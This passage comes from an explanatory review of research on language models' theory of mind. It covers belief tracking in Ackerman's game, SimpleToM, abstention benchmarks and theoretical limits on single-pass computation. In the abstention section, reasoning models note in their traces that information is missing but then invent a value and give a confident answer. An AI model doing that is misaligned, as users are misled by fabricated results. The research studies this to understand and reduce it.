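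Training can also teach a model to choose more carefully what to share. Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a few hundred invented examples, with a reward that rose when an answer included required information and fell when it included restricted information. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* reports that Qwen2.5-7B left out all the restricted information in 75.0% of test cases after training, up from 46.9%. It also included everything required slightly more often, in 67.2% of cases instead of 62.5%, so the improvement can't have come from sharing less of everything.

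General reasoning training did not have this benefit. Before the privacy training, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B left out all the restricted information in 29.7% of cases, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary version. Lan and colleagues suspect that its training focused too heavily on science and code.

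## Is the missing step restraint, or working out who knows what?

When Claude Opus 4.6 answers without thinking and tells B about the orange, there are two likely explanations. The model may have worked out that B is already right but failed to hold back. Or it may never have worked out B's belief in a form that could affect its choice, and instead followed a simple rule such as telling anyone who has left the room.

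Ackerman tried to separate these explanations with two control experiments on models without thinking.

### The game with the beliefs written out

The first control replaced the story with a list that had one line per player. For the orange scenario, the list would show that the model knows the bag contains an orange, that B and C each believe it contains an orange, and that D knows what it contains. The rules and points stayed the same, and the model still had to reply with only an action. These are the average scores, in per cent, of the seven capable models whose individual results appeared earlier.

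| | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate Knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| True vs False Belief | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Teammate vs Opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 |
| Strategic deception | 14.8 | 28.6 |

True vs False Belief matters most here, because it includes the needless Tells to a teammate. GPT-5.2-chat was already near the maximum, but the other six models rose from an average of 58.6% to 96.9%. Five of the seven scored 100%, so they passed every time B already had the right answer. These scores would be unlikely if the models could not resist telling teammates the answer to whatever they are about to be asked. Ackerman concludes that the models are weak at tracking who knows what in a form that can support a decision.

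The result is weaker evidence against a narrower habit, such as telling anyone who has left the room. The story mentions that B leaves but the list doesn't, so replacing the story with the list removes the cue for the habit as well as supplying B's belief. The list is also shorter, and it leaves only a comparison between what B believes is in the bag and what is actually there. Length alone probably wasn't the difficulty, since in a separate experiment extra events had only small and inconsistent effects, while extra changes in what players knew or believed lowered scores. But a better control would keep the whole story and add the list.

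The list helped much less when Ackerman gave it to the seven weakest models still available. Their average on True vs False Belief rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%. Kimi K2 rose from 40.0% to 81.7% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 25.0% to 68.3%, but four others ended up between 50.0% and 51.7%, about the score for always giving the same answer. Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 40.0% to zero, apparently because it treated the list as an answer key. So the list does not make the game trivial, and some models need help with more than working out the beliefs.

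### Why opponents are different

Even capable models made many mistakes with the list when an opponent had to answer, as their scores show. In 50 of the 100 Teammate vs Opponent trials, the model should ask or tell its teammate, and these trials also count towards Self Knowledge and Teammate Knowledge. Five models scored 100% on both of those conditions with the list, so they must have got all 50 right. Subtracting 50 from their Teammate vs Opponent scores therefore gives the number of opponent trials they got right.

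| Model, with the list | Teammate vs Opponent (%) | Opponent trials correct, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 95 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 5 |

In 30 of these 50 trials, the opponent has a false belief and will give the wrong answer if left alone. Even if Claude Sonnet 4 got all of the other 20 wrong, it must have got at least 25 of these 30 wrong, most likely by telling the opponent the truth. The list already included what the opponent believed, so working out that belief can't have been the missing step.

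This could be a lack of restraint, or the model may have overlooked that the player was an opponent, since the list doesn't repeat the teams given in the rules. The list was enough for GPT-4o, whose score rose from 77% to 99%.

### Asking what B believes

The second control kept the story and asked a question with a one-word answer, such as "What does B believe the bag contains?" Six of the capable models together made one mistake in about 300 answers (99.7% correct). Ackerman excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it didn't keep its answers to one word.

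These models can therefore name a false belief in a single pass when asked. The control doesn't show whether they knew what B believed when they made needless Tells, because it scored the question only on scenarios where B's belief was false, and needless Tells to a teammate happen when the belief is true. In the false-belief scenarios the models often acted correctly anyway, and Opus 4.6 almost always did.

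A model could also do well on this question by naming whatever used to be in the container, much as o3-mini at high effort nearly always gave the outdated location in the reworded Sally-Anne stories. One of the game's true-belief scenarios would expose this shortcut. In that scenario, the model moves a brick out of the box and puts in a stapler while B watches, then B leaves. B correctly believes that the box contains the stapler, but the shortcut gives "brick". The orange scenario is a much weaker test for the shortcut, because the orange is the only object ever in the bag.

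On a second question, whether B knew for certain what the container held, the models were right 95.0% of the time. The answer depended only on whether B was still in the room. Someone who has left can't be certain, even if their belief is true, so a model that acted on this answer would tell B about the orange. Perhaps, when they don't think before answering, these models readily detect whether B is certain but not whether B is right. That would explain why they so often tell absent teammates things the teammates already believe, though neither control tests this explanation directly.

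Together, the two controls suggest that capable models make needless Tells to a teammate mainly because they fail to work out B's belief when choosing an action, rather than because they lack restraint. They can work it out when asked. Most of the weakest models, by contrast, played no better than chance even with the list, although the group named B's false belief 78.6% of the time on average when asked directly. GPT-4o Mini answered only 16.0% of these questions correctly and named the real contents every time it was wrong.

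### Handing the record-keeping to a program

Evidence from longer stories also suggests that much of the difficulty is keeping track of events. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, split answering a question into three steps. A language model first turns the story into a list of events. An ordinary program then works out the situation after each event, including what each person has seen or heard. Finally, the language model answers the question using the program's record.

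The program follows fixed rules for seven actions, such as opening a container or telling somebody something. For instance, a person can open a fridge only if they are in the same room as it, and opening it adds its contents to the objects they have seen. If the model lists an impossible event, the program ignores it.

The table gives GPT-4o's percentage accuracy on MMToM-QA, the benchmark about people searching a home, and on MuMa-ToM, which involves several people who act and talk. The two middle rows give results for versions of the method with part of it left out.

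| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt only | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| The model writes the rules itself | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| The model lists the events, but no program tracks them | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| Full method | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 |

Listing the events raised GPT-4o's MMToM-QA score by 16.0 points, although some of this may come from calling the model three times instead of once. The program's record added another 10.9 points without further calls, so this gain comes from reliable tracking.

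Most of the improvement on MMToM-QA was in questions about a person's goals. GPT-4o rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on these, but only from 85.3% to 91.0% on questions about beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 37.5 points on goals and lost 0.6 on beliefs. A record of what somebody has seen and passed over evidently makes it much easier to infer what they are looking for. The overall gain is also a little smaller than it looks, because GPT-4o's starting average of 61.4% gives goal questions extra weight. With equal weights, it would be 64.4%.

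Yi and colleagues then examined 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong, 20 from each benchmark. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete, and in the other 27 the model drew the wrong conclusion from a correct record. In one of those 27, Karen opens a fridge, then opens a microwave containing a bag of chips and leaves the chips there. When asked whether she was more likely to be looking for chips or a remote control, GPT-4o chose the chips. The full method got about 12% of questions wrong, so they estimate that mistaken reasoning from a correct record accounts for roughly eight of those 12 percentage points.

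They argue that models lose marks on these benchmarks mainly because they keep unreliable records, and that longer reasoning is partly an inefficient way to make up for this. This fits the results on HopToM, where thinking helped a great deal and a simple program with a correct record answered every test question correctly. A more direct test would give the same record to a reasoning model with thinking on and off. If the model uses its trace mainly to keep track of events, thinking should help much less when it already has the record.

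There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers wrote the rules to suit this kind of story, and they acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect how well the rules fit the benchmarks. Second, the program works out who has seen and heard what, which is a large part of belief tracking. Yi and colleagues call this record-keeping, but that description also fits much of what most people mean by theory of mind.

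### When a model has the belief but doesn't use it

Models make mistakes even on stories so short that there is hardly anything to track. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody is unaware of an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

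The table shows accuracy in per cent. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The last four models are reasoning models.

| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
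| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Almost every model in the table correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould, but many predict or judge her behaviour as if she knew. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview do better than the non-reasoning models, while GPT-5 predicts behaviour slightly less well than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More thinking didn't help o1 much. At high effort, it scored 60.2% on predicting behaviour and 33.3% on judging it, each within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual score.

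The near-perfect scores on the first question are less impressive than they look, because somebody is unaware of something in every story and so the right answer is always "no". The very small Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8%, while the larger 3B version scored only 62.1%, which suggests that a tendency to answer "no" can produce a high score. As in Ackerman's direct-question control, true-belief stories would help rule this out.

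Gu and colleagues also tried several prompts on three non-reasoning models. One included the first question and the model's answer as a reminder. Another included an instruction to think step by step, and a third added an instruction to consider what each person was or wasn't aware of. In each cell, the first score is for predicting behaviour and the second for judging it.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
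|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49.5, 15.3 | 58.2, 10.0 | 67.0, 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 62.8, 39.2 | 57.2, 35.2 | 77.2, 39.4 |
| Reminder of the model's answer | 82.8, 42.2 | 89.5, 25.8 | 96.9, 84.1 |
| Think about who is aware of what | 87.4, 86.7 | 87.5, 79.9 | 92.7, 77.8 |
| Reminder, and think about awareness | 93.5, 94.7 | 94.9, 90.7 | 96.9, 96.5 |

The reminder keeps the whole story, so it avoids the main weakness of the list in the game. It raised the scores for predicting behaviour by about 30 points or more, using only a belief that the model had already inferred. This fits the idea that the models can work out the belief but don't do so, or don't use it, when the question is about something else. But the reminder also gives a hint that awareness matters, and that alone could change the answer.

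GPT-4o can reason step by step without checking what a character knows. In one example, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. Asked what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o reasons that the neighbour's main concern will be safety, so the neighbour will keep away and alert animal control. The reasoning leaves out whether the neighbour could know about the snake. When prompted to think about awareness, GPT-4o writes that the neighbour doesn't know.

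The results for judging behaviour are harder to explain. GPT-4o and Llama still scored below 50% with the reminder, which put the belief they needed in the prompt. They may have failed to set aside what they knew about the mould, or taken "reasonable" to mean something like "safe". In one trace, Claude called an action unreasonable whether or not the person knew about the problem. The exact wording is probably not the cause, since several versions of the question all gave scores below 30%, and people answered the three kinds of question about equally well.

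*BASIS* (2026), a benchmark of interactive tasks, also found that models generally do better when they explicitly use the mental states they have inferred.

### A similar debate about children

Psychologists have long debated a similar question about young children. Children begin to pass false-belief tests at around age four, when their executive function is also improving. Executive function is a set of skills for controlling thought and action, including working memory and the ability to hold back a response. Children with better executive function tend to do better on the tests, even after researchers account for age and verbal intelligence.

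According to expression accounts, children need these skills to show what they already understand. A three-year-old may know where Sally thinks the marble is but be unable to resist pointing to where it really is. According to emergence accounts, children need the skills to come to understand beliefs in the first place. *Executive Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001), which distinguishes the two, concludes that the pooled results of earlier studies fit emergence accounts well but don't entirely rule out expression accounts.

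Some of the evidence for expression comes from deception tasks. In *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties with Deception* (1998), three-year-olds often misled someone with a picture or an arrow, but failed when they had to point to the wrong place themselves. Apparently they could deceive, but not when it meant overriding the habit of pointing truthfully.

Powell and Carey (2017), in *Executive function depletion in children and its impact on theory of mind*, tried to temporarily reduce children's self-control, for example by leaving five-year-olds alone for five minutes with a box of toys they had agreed not to open. After such tasks, four- and five-year-olds became worse at explaining what people do because of false beliefs, and five-year-olds became worse at predicting it. Children of this age usually pass such tests, so they presumably still had the concept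 of a false belief. However, Powell and Carey acknowledge that a large replication study with adults did not find this kind of depletion effect.

If executive function only helped children express what they knew, it should matter more on tests that demand more self-control. *The Relation Between Executive Function and Theory of Mind* (2015) found that it was just as closely related to performance on less demanding tests, which favours emergence, though the study included only 43 children. The two accounts are also compatible. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) treat inhibition as part of reasoning about beliefs, because it helps a child select the right belief among several candidates. They suggest that children may learn about false beliefs as this ability improves. If something similar happens in language models, restraint and working out who knows what are not entirely separate steps.

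The expression account closely resembles the restraint explanation, and the pointing experiment is a good parallel for a model that tells an opponent the truth. The emergence account describes how children learn over months or years, so its counterpart in a language model would be training, not thinking before a single answer.

A needless Tell to a teammate also differs from a child's mistake in the Sally-Anne test. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside the marble's real location. When B already believes that the bag contains an orange, B's belief matches the facts, and the model only has to refrain from telling B.

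## Why does thinking help models notice what they themselves do not know?

In the Self Knowledge condition of Ackerman's game, the model itself has to name what a container holds. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the model then leaves the room, while B, C and D stay. Somebody may have moved the apple since, so Ackerman counts asking B, the model's teammate, as correct. The other half of the score comes from scenarios in which the model is still in the room and should pass.

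Because asking costs half a point, it pays only if the apple is more likely gone than not, and that assumes B is honest. If B might lie, the case for asking is weaker still. Let q be the probability that the apple is still in the box, and h the probability that B tells the truth. Passing earns q points on average and asking earns h − 0.5, so the model should ask only if

q < h − 0.5

For example, if B lies one time in ten, q has to be below 0.4. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily. In the scenarios Ackerman prints, there is at most one pause, marked by an ellipsis, after the model leaves. A player who thinks there is a 30% chance of a change during that pause knows that the apple may be gone but should still pass.

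### What the models did

Without thinking, no model scored notably above 50%, which is what a model gets by always passing. GPT-4o did best of the seven capable models, with 62.5%. If it always passed when it was in the room, it asked B in only a quarter of the trials where it should have.

Newer and generally more capable models did no better than others, and a model's score on this condition did not correlate with its score on any other. However, several of the best models gave the same response every time, so their responses had no variation that could correlate with other scores. This weakens the lack of correlation as evidence of a separate ability.

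When models could think, their scores rose with their general ability, and some recent models matched the human participants. But the people had an advantage because they played all 26 scenarios, so they could learn from the others that objects often move while somebody is out of the room. The models were given each scenario in a separate call, with only the rules as guidance.

### Telling the model, and asking it

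The two controls described in the previous section also covered the model's own knowledge. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the six capable models that took both, all of which ran without thinking.

| Model | Choosing an action | Choosing an action from the list | Asked whether it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0 | 100.0 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 52.5 |
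| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 100.0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 74.2 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 included, the list raised the average from 53.2% to 91.9%. Six of the seven models reached 100%, but DeepSeek V3.1 got worse.

As a control, Ackerman asked the models directly whether they knew for certain what the container currently held. The six models were right 61.5% of the time on average, against 95.0% for the same question about B. GPT-5.2-chat, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 hardly did better than a model that always gives the same answer. The penalty for asking can't explain this, because the control has no penalty for admitting uncertainty.

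Gemini 3 Flash did much better. If it always answered "yes" when it was in the room, it said it wasn't certain in 55% of the trials where it was outside. Yet its score of exactly 50% in the game suggests that it never asked B. It may have failed to act on its uncertainty, or it may have made a sensible bet that nothing had moved. The seven weakest models averaged 73.8% on the direct question, better than the capable ones, so not all non-thinking models are unable to report their own ignorance.

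The comparison with B is also less fair than it looks. Whenever the right answer about B is "no", the story includes the change that B missed, so the model can answer by spotting that event. When the right answer about the model is "no", the story includes no change, because the model's character wasn't there to see one. The model then has to recognize that something could have changed even though the story doesn't mention it.

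A fairer test would send both B and the model out of the room while the opponents stay inside, then ask whether B knows for certain what is in the box. If models then answered "no" for B and "yes" for themselves, they would have a real difficulty with their own perspective.

### Where the traces turn

GPT-5 passes in the apple scenario when it answers at once. With thinking on, it first considers that the others could have made changes it didn't see. It works out that nobody has entered or left since, so B, C and D must still be inside with the box. It notes that passing would earn a full point if nothing had changed, but asks B because this is safer, without ever estimating how likely a change is.

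Ackerman also prints three traces from DeepSeek-R1 on nearly identical scenarios. In the successful one, R1 first concludes that, as far as it knows, the stapler it saw is still in the box. Then it writes "But wait" and notes that somebody could have moved it. It checks that B is still in the room, calculates that asking would net half a point, and chooses that over risking a wrong answer.

R1 raises the same possibility in both failed traces. In one, C has put a brick in a basket, and R1 copies out the rule that moves made in a player's absence will not be described to that player. A few paragraphs later it reverses the rule, reasoning that the story describes all events and so nothing can have happened. The prompt introduces the story as what the player sees, but R1 treats it as a complete record of events. It then argues several times that asking would waste half a point.

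The other failure is closer to a reasonable decision. R1 writes that it can't be certain the brick is still in the bag. It calculates that passing earns one point if the brick is there and that asking an honest teammate earns half a point either way, so the choice depends on whether the brick is more likely than not to be there. It then assumes that nothing happened unless the story mentions it, and passes, which is correct under that assumption.

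In all four traces, R1 considered the possibility of an unseen change while thinking. Its choice then depended on what it inferred from the story not mentioning one. Four examples chosen for publication can't show how often either step goes wrong, but they do show that a model can notice its own ignorance and still fail this condition.

### "I" and "you"

Ackerman also found that, across thinking models, performance tended to be worse when the model called itself "you" in its traces and, up to a point, better when it used "I". Very heavy use of "I" occurred in traces where the model kept insisting that it knew things. Ackerman thinks this pattern makes it less likely that the traces merely trigger memorised responses.

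Perhaps writing "I" helps a model take the player's point of view and remember that the player can't see into the room. But the wording could equally be a by-product. A model that treats the story as a puzzle about somebody else will naturally write "you", and the pronoun need not affect its answer. R1's "you" trace also differs from the other two in style, with a summary and bulleted notes. In the failure about the brick in the bag, the model writes "I" throughout.

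An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the wording. *EgoSocialArena* (2024) rewrites standard belief stories so that one of the characters is "you", and the same method could be used in reverse to give Ackerman's player a name. Pronouns do seem to matter in other tests. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), models correctly confirmed that somebody held a false belief about 80.7% of the time when that person was James or Mary, but only 54.4% of the time when the prompt began "I believe". The "I" there is the user, though, so this is no direct evidence about how models represent themselves.

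### A missing ability or an unstated convention?

Ackerman's explanation is that non-thinking models have a specific difficulty in seeing themselves as a player subject to the same rules as the others. There is a good case for this. The prompt contains everything a model needs, including the rule about undescribed moves, yet three of the most capable models nearly always failed to recognise their uncertainty even when asked about it directly. The same models could name a teammate's false belief on request, so thinking about others could build on an ability they already had. The results on models' own uncertainty are therefore the clearest sign in the game that thinking supplies something some models could not otherwise report.

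The other explanation is that models assume, as readers usually do, that nothing relevant happened unless the story mentions it. In most stories, an apple stays in its box unless we are told that somebody moved it. The rules of the game rule out this assumption only indirectly, but the list does so explicitly, because the line for an absent player ends with "Things can happen while you are out of the room." That sentence may explain much of the difference between the list and the ordinary story. An easy test would be to add it to the ordinary story and change nothing else, but Ackerman did not do this.

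The load experiments fit the second explanation slightly better. Extra changes in what the players knew or believed lowered thinking models' scores in the conditions about other players, but not in Self Knowledge. Ackerman sees this as suggestive evidence that models solve Self Knowledge without tracking mental states through the story. They hardly need to track them, because the answer depends only on whether the model is outside at the end and its teammate is still inside. Models that fail this condition without thinking are therefore unlikely to fail because they lack room to keep track of events.

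Some of the same models also recognise what they have not seen when a test makes it obvious that they can say so. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) asked models about simulated rooms, some of which they had not observed, and allowed "can't determine" as an answer. On the questions about uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors 3.4% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 1.1%, with thinking on or off. GPT-4o made errors 0.5% of the time. These questions are easier in one respect, because a model has no old belief to give up about a room it has never seen. The non-thinking models could also use up to 256 tokens per answer, so they may not have answered in a single pass.

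Studies of children raise the same problem of interpretation. Ackerman notes that a comparable ability appears only after the age of five. In the tasks behind this claim, children know that one of several toys is in a box but haven't seen which, and those up to six often say they know which one it is. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, instead had a partner who needed the child's advice ask the question. Three-year-olds then said they didn't know in 81.0% of trials in which they had seen the toy only through a blurry window, and in 1.6% of trials in which they had seen it clearly.

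The first figure was 45.3% when the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked the question. The control studies gave mixed evidence on whether the social setting caused the improvement, and the children had learned beforehand that it was fine not to know. Still, a wrong "yes" evidently doesn't prove that a child can't recognise ignorance, and the same caution applies to a model's "yes".

### Confidence without thinking

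Outside this game, non-thinking models have some access to what they don't know. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) gave models difficult factual and scientific questions and let them answer or delegate to a teammate whose record they had seen. Many models were more likely to answer questions they had previously got right, even after accounting for signs of difficulty in the questions. The effect was weak, with correlations of at most 0.3, but it was generally stronger in newer models, a trend that Self Knowledge scores did not show.

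The difference may depend on what the model doesn't know. When it can't recall an obscure fact, several answers may compete inside the network, which gives it a signal of low confidence. An unseen change to the apple produces no such signal because the story supports only one answer. To recognize its ignorance, the model has to reason from where it was standing in the story.

Some models in the earlier study were also very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Similar reluctance could make a model pass when it should ask B, but then the list would have had less effect than it did. The study doesn't show whether thinking helps. Thinking models seemed to do worse on a measure based on how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers, but they usually ended up almost certain of one answer, so there was little variation to measure.

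*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared how confident models say they are with how often they are right. The two matched more closely in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons, and the match improved as the reasoning went on. The most useful comparison would be Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, but the published results for its thinking mode are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, which looks like a copying error. In contrast, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that the confidence of thinking models and comparison models was about equally well calibrated, even though thinking models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the test, and comparison models in 4% to 28%.

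### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Asking B is a way of acting on ignorance, and so is declining to answer a question that lacks necessary information. Reasoning models are often worse at declining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on, and found that the reasoning models correctly declined 24% less on average. Letting one of the reasoning models think for longer, without changing its weights, made it more accurate on answerable questions, but no better at declining on one set of mathematics problems and worse on another. The traces did contain more expressions of uncertainty, but the final answers left them out.

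The effect of thinking varies with the model. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models did worse than their ordinary versions, despite being told in the prompt that information might be missing. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which uses questions about videos, thinking made one model 4 to 13 points better at recognising unanswerable questions and another worse.

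Models often seem to detect that a problem is unanswerable well before they answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted reasoning models working on impossible mathematics problems. In more than half of the cases where the original response had run to 10,000 tokens without reaching a conclusion, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted at some point. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could also usually distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, with an accuracy above 80% for most models by the end of the reasoning trace.

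*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem says that each minute after the sixteenth costs twenty cents, but omits the rate for the first sixteen. Reasoning models regularly point this out in their traces, then invent a rate and calculate a price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly noticed such a missing fact, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

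When two added sentences told Qwen3-4B to answer if the question was answerable from the given information and to abstain if it wasn't, the model correctly declined 74.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%. Its accuracy on answerable ones hardly changed (90.3%, down from 90.6%). It also used fewer tokens thinking about the unanswerable questions, an average of 1,647 instead of 4,524.

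## Can extra tokens compute what a single pass cannot?

A model that thinks before answering runs many more passes, so it can do more computation, and it produces text that it can refer back to. Either could explain why thinking helps. There is a well-developed mathematical theory of the extra computation, at least for idealised models.

### Layers and written steps

In a single pass, a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers, which limits how long a chain of such calculations can be. A longer prompt lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain.

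Writing a token lets the model carry out more steps in sequence than a single pass allows. The last layer's output token becomes the first layer's input on the next pass, which therefore starts with that result and can use every layer for the next step. Later passes can also use the numbers the network computed for earlier tokens, but each layer receives only what the layer below it produced, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token.

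The theory concerns which problems a model with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of every length n, and how this changes with the number of tokens it may write before answering. The table combines results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

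| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC⁰, problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds however long the input is |
| About log n | Still at most TC⁰ |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out by reading the input once |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

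For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about ten. In theory, writing ten intermediate tokens therefore adds little computational power, while writing 1,000 adds a lot.

The standard example is tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. The objects have 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can track them by updating once per rearrangement. A model can do the same by writing about one token per rearrangement. Without written steps, no model with a fixed number of layers can do this for series of every length, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) still describes the claim that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ as a conjecture in November 2026.

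*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter limit without relying on a conjecture. It considers models that store every number with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, much as real models do. Without written steps, such a model cannot even tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, if it must handle strings of every length.

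The results about what written steps make possible also rest on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use idealised attention that is divided evenly among the best-matching tokens, and they slightly change how each layer rescales its input. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but that doesn't mean training would find them.

Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on the five-object problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With written steps, even transformers with few layers learned the task. The researchers also trained some models to predict the intermediate results without writing them down before answering, and those models did badly too. So the advantage came from having the steps available when answering, not just from more informative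 training data.

### Following a story with an absent character

This example shows what serial updating involves. Three identical closed tins stand in a row, containing coins, keys and stamps from left to right. Maya and Tom both know this. The table lists the contents from left to right after each event.

| Event | What the tins contain | What Maya believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | coins, keys, stamps | coins, keys, stamps |
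| Tom swaps the left and middle tins | keys, coins, stamps | keys, coins, stamps |
| Maya leaves | keys, coins, stamps | keys, coins, stamps |
| Tom swaps the middle and right tins | keys, stamps, coins | keys, coins, stamps |
| Tom swaps the left and middle tins | stamps, keys, coins | keys, coins, stamps |
| Maya comes back | stamps, keys, coins | keys, coins, stamps |
| Tom swaps the left and right tins | coins, keys, stamps | stamps, coins, keys |

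The tins end up where they started, but Maya is now wrong about all three, and she thinks the left tin contains stamps. To work this out, a model has to apply the last swap to the outdated belief she held when she returned. If it writes out the table, it needs only one small update per line.

A single pass can take a shortcut, because a network can combine swaps without knowing what is in the tins. For example, the two swaps Maya missed together move the left tin to the middle, the middle tin to the right and the right tin to the left. The network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so eight swaps take three rounds instead of eight. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found evidence that some models trained on series of 100 rearrangements use a method like this. To find Maya's belief, the network would also have to leave out the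 swaps she missed.

The theorem about rearrangements doesn't apply when there are only three tins. Models with a fixed number of layers have shortcuts for tracking three or four objects through a sequence of any length, and the difficulty begins with five objects.

Most false-belief tests are easier still. When Anne moves the marble to the box, the story gives both the object and its new location, so earlier moves no longer matter. Sally's belief depends only on the last move she saw. In Ackerman's game, B's belief about the bag likewise depends on the last time B saw its contents change. A model has to find the right event but doesn't have to work through a long chain of updates. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect a single pass to fail at these tests.

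By contrast, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) links the five-object problem to following chess moves written only as start and end squares, and to working out what a Python program does. Stories about beliefs could be this hard, but they would need to be more like the one about the tins, with more objects and many more swaps.

### Why short stories are different

We can't work out the input length at which a particular model will fail from a limit that holds for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate the input length that a given number of layers can handle. For problems that need only a fixed number of internal states, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for up to 440,000. The input length doubles about twelve times between those two figures, so each doubling needs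 about four more layers.

Thirty-two layers would easily be enough to process a dozen events if each were a single symbol. In a real story, each event is a sentence, and the model has to use some of its layers to interpret it. Even so, a modern model should have enough layers for most of the stories in theory-of-mind tests.

A model with enough layers can still fail. Lee tested Qwen3.8-27B on rearrangements of five items. With two events and no written reasoning, it answered 3 of 100 questions correctly, and it usually just repeated the latest event. When it wrote out the steps, it got 96 of 100 right, and it made no mistakes in the tests with 8, 16 and 32 events.

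A 27-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to run out of layers when tracking only two events. A more plausible explanation is that it never learned to combine rearrangements within a single pass. A large gain from thinking therefore doesn't show that a single pass with different weights would also fail.

Lee also gave models stories in which five people repeatedly swap rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens per swap at each length, as one would expect if the model updates everyone's room after every swap. Sonnet 5.5 solved all five of the longest stories, but four of the ten models tested at that length solved none. One of those four ran out of tokens every time.

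These tasks involve no beliefs, and Lee's paper promotes an alternative in which a program does the updating. But the results show that written steps can make a very large difference to a task that requires serial updating, and that being able to write them is sometimes not enough.

### How a single pass retrieves a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside models when they answer questions about beliefs. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most detail and also tested Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

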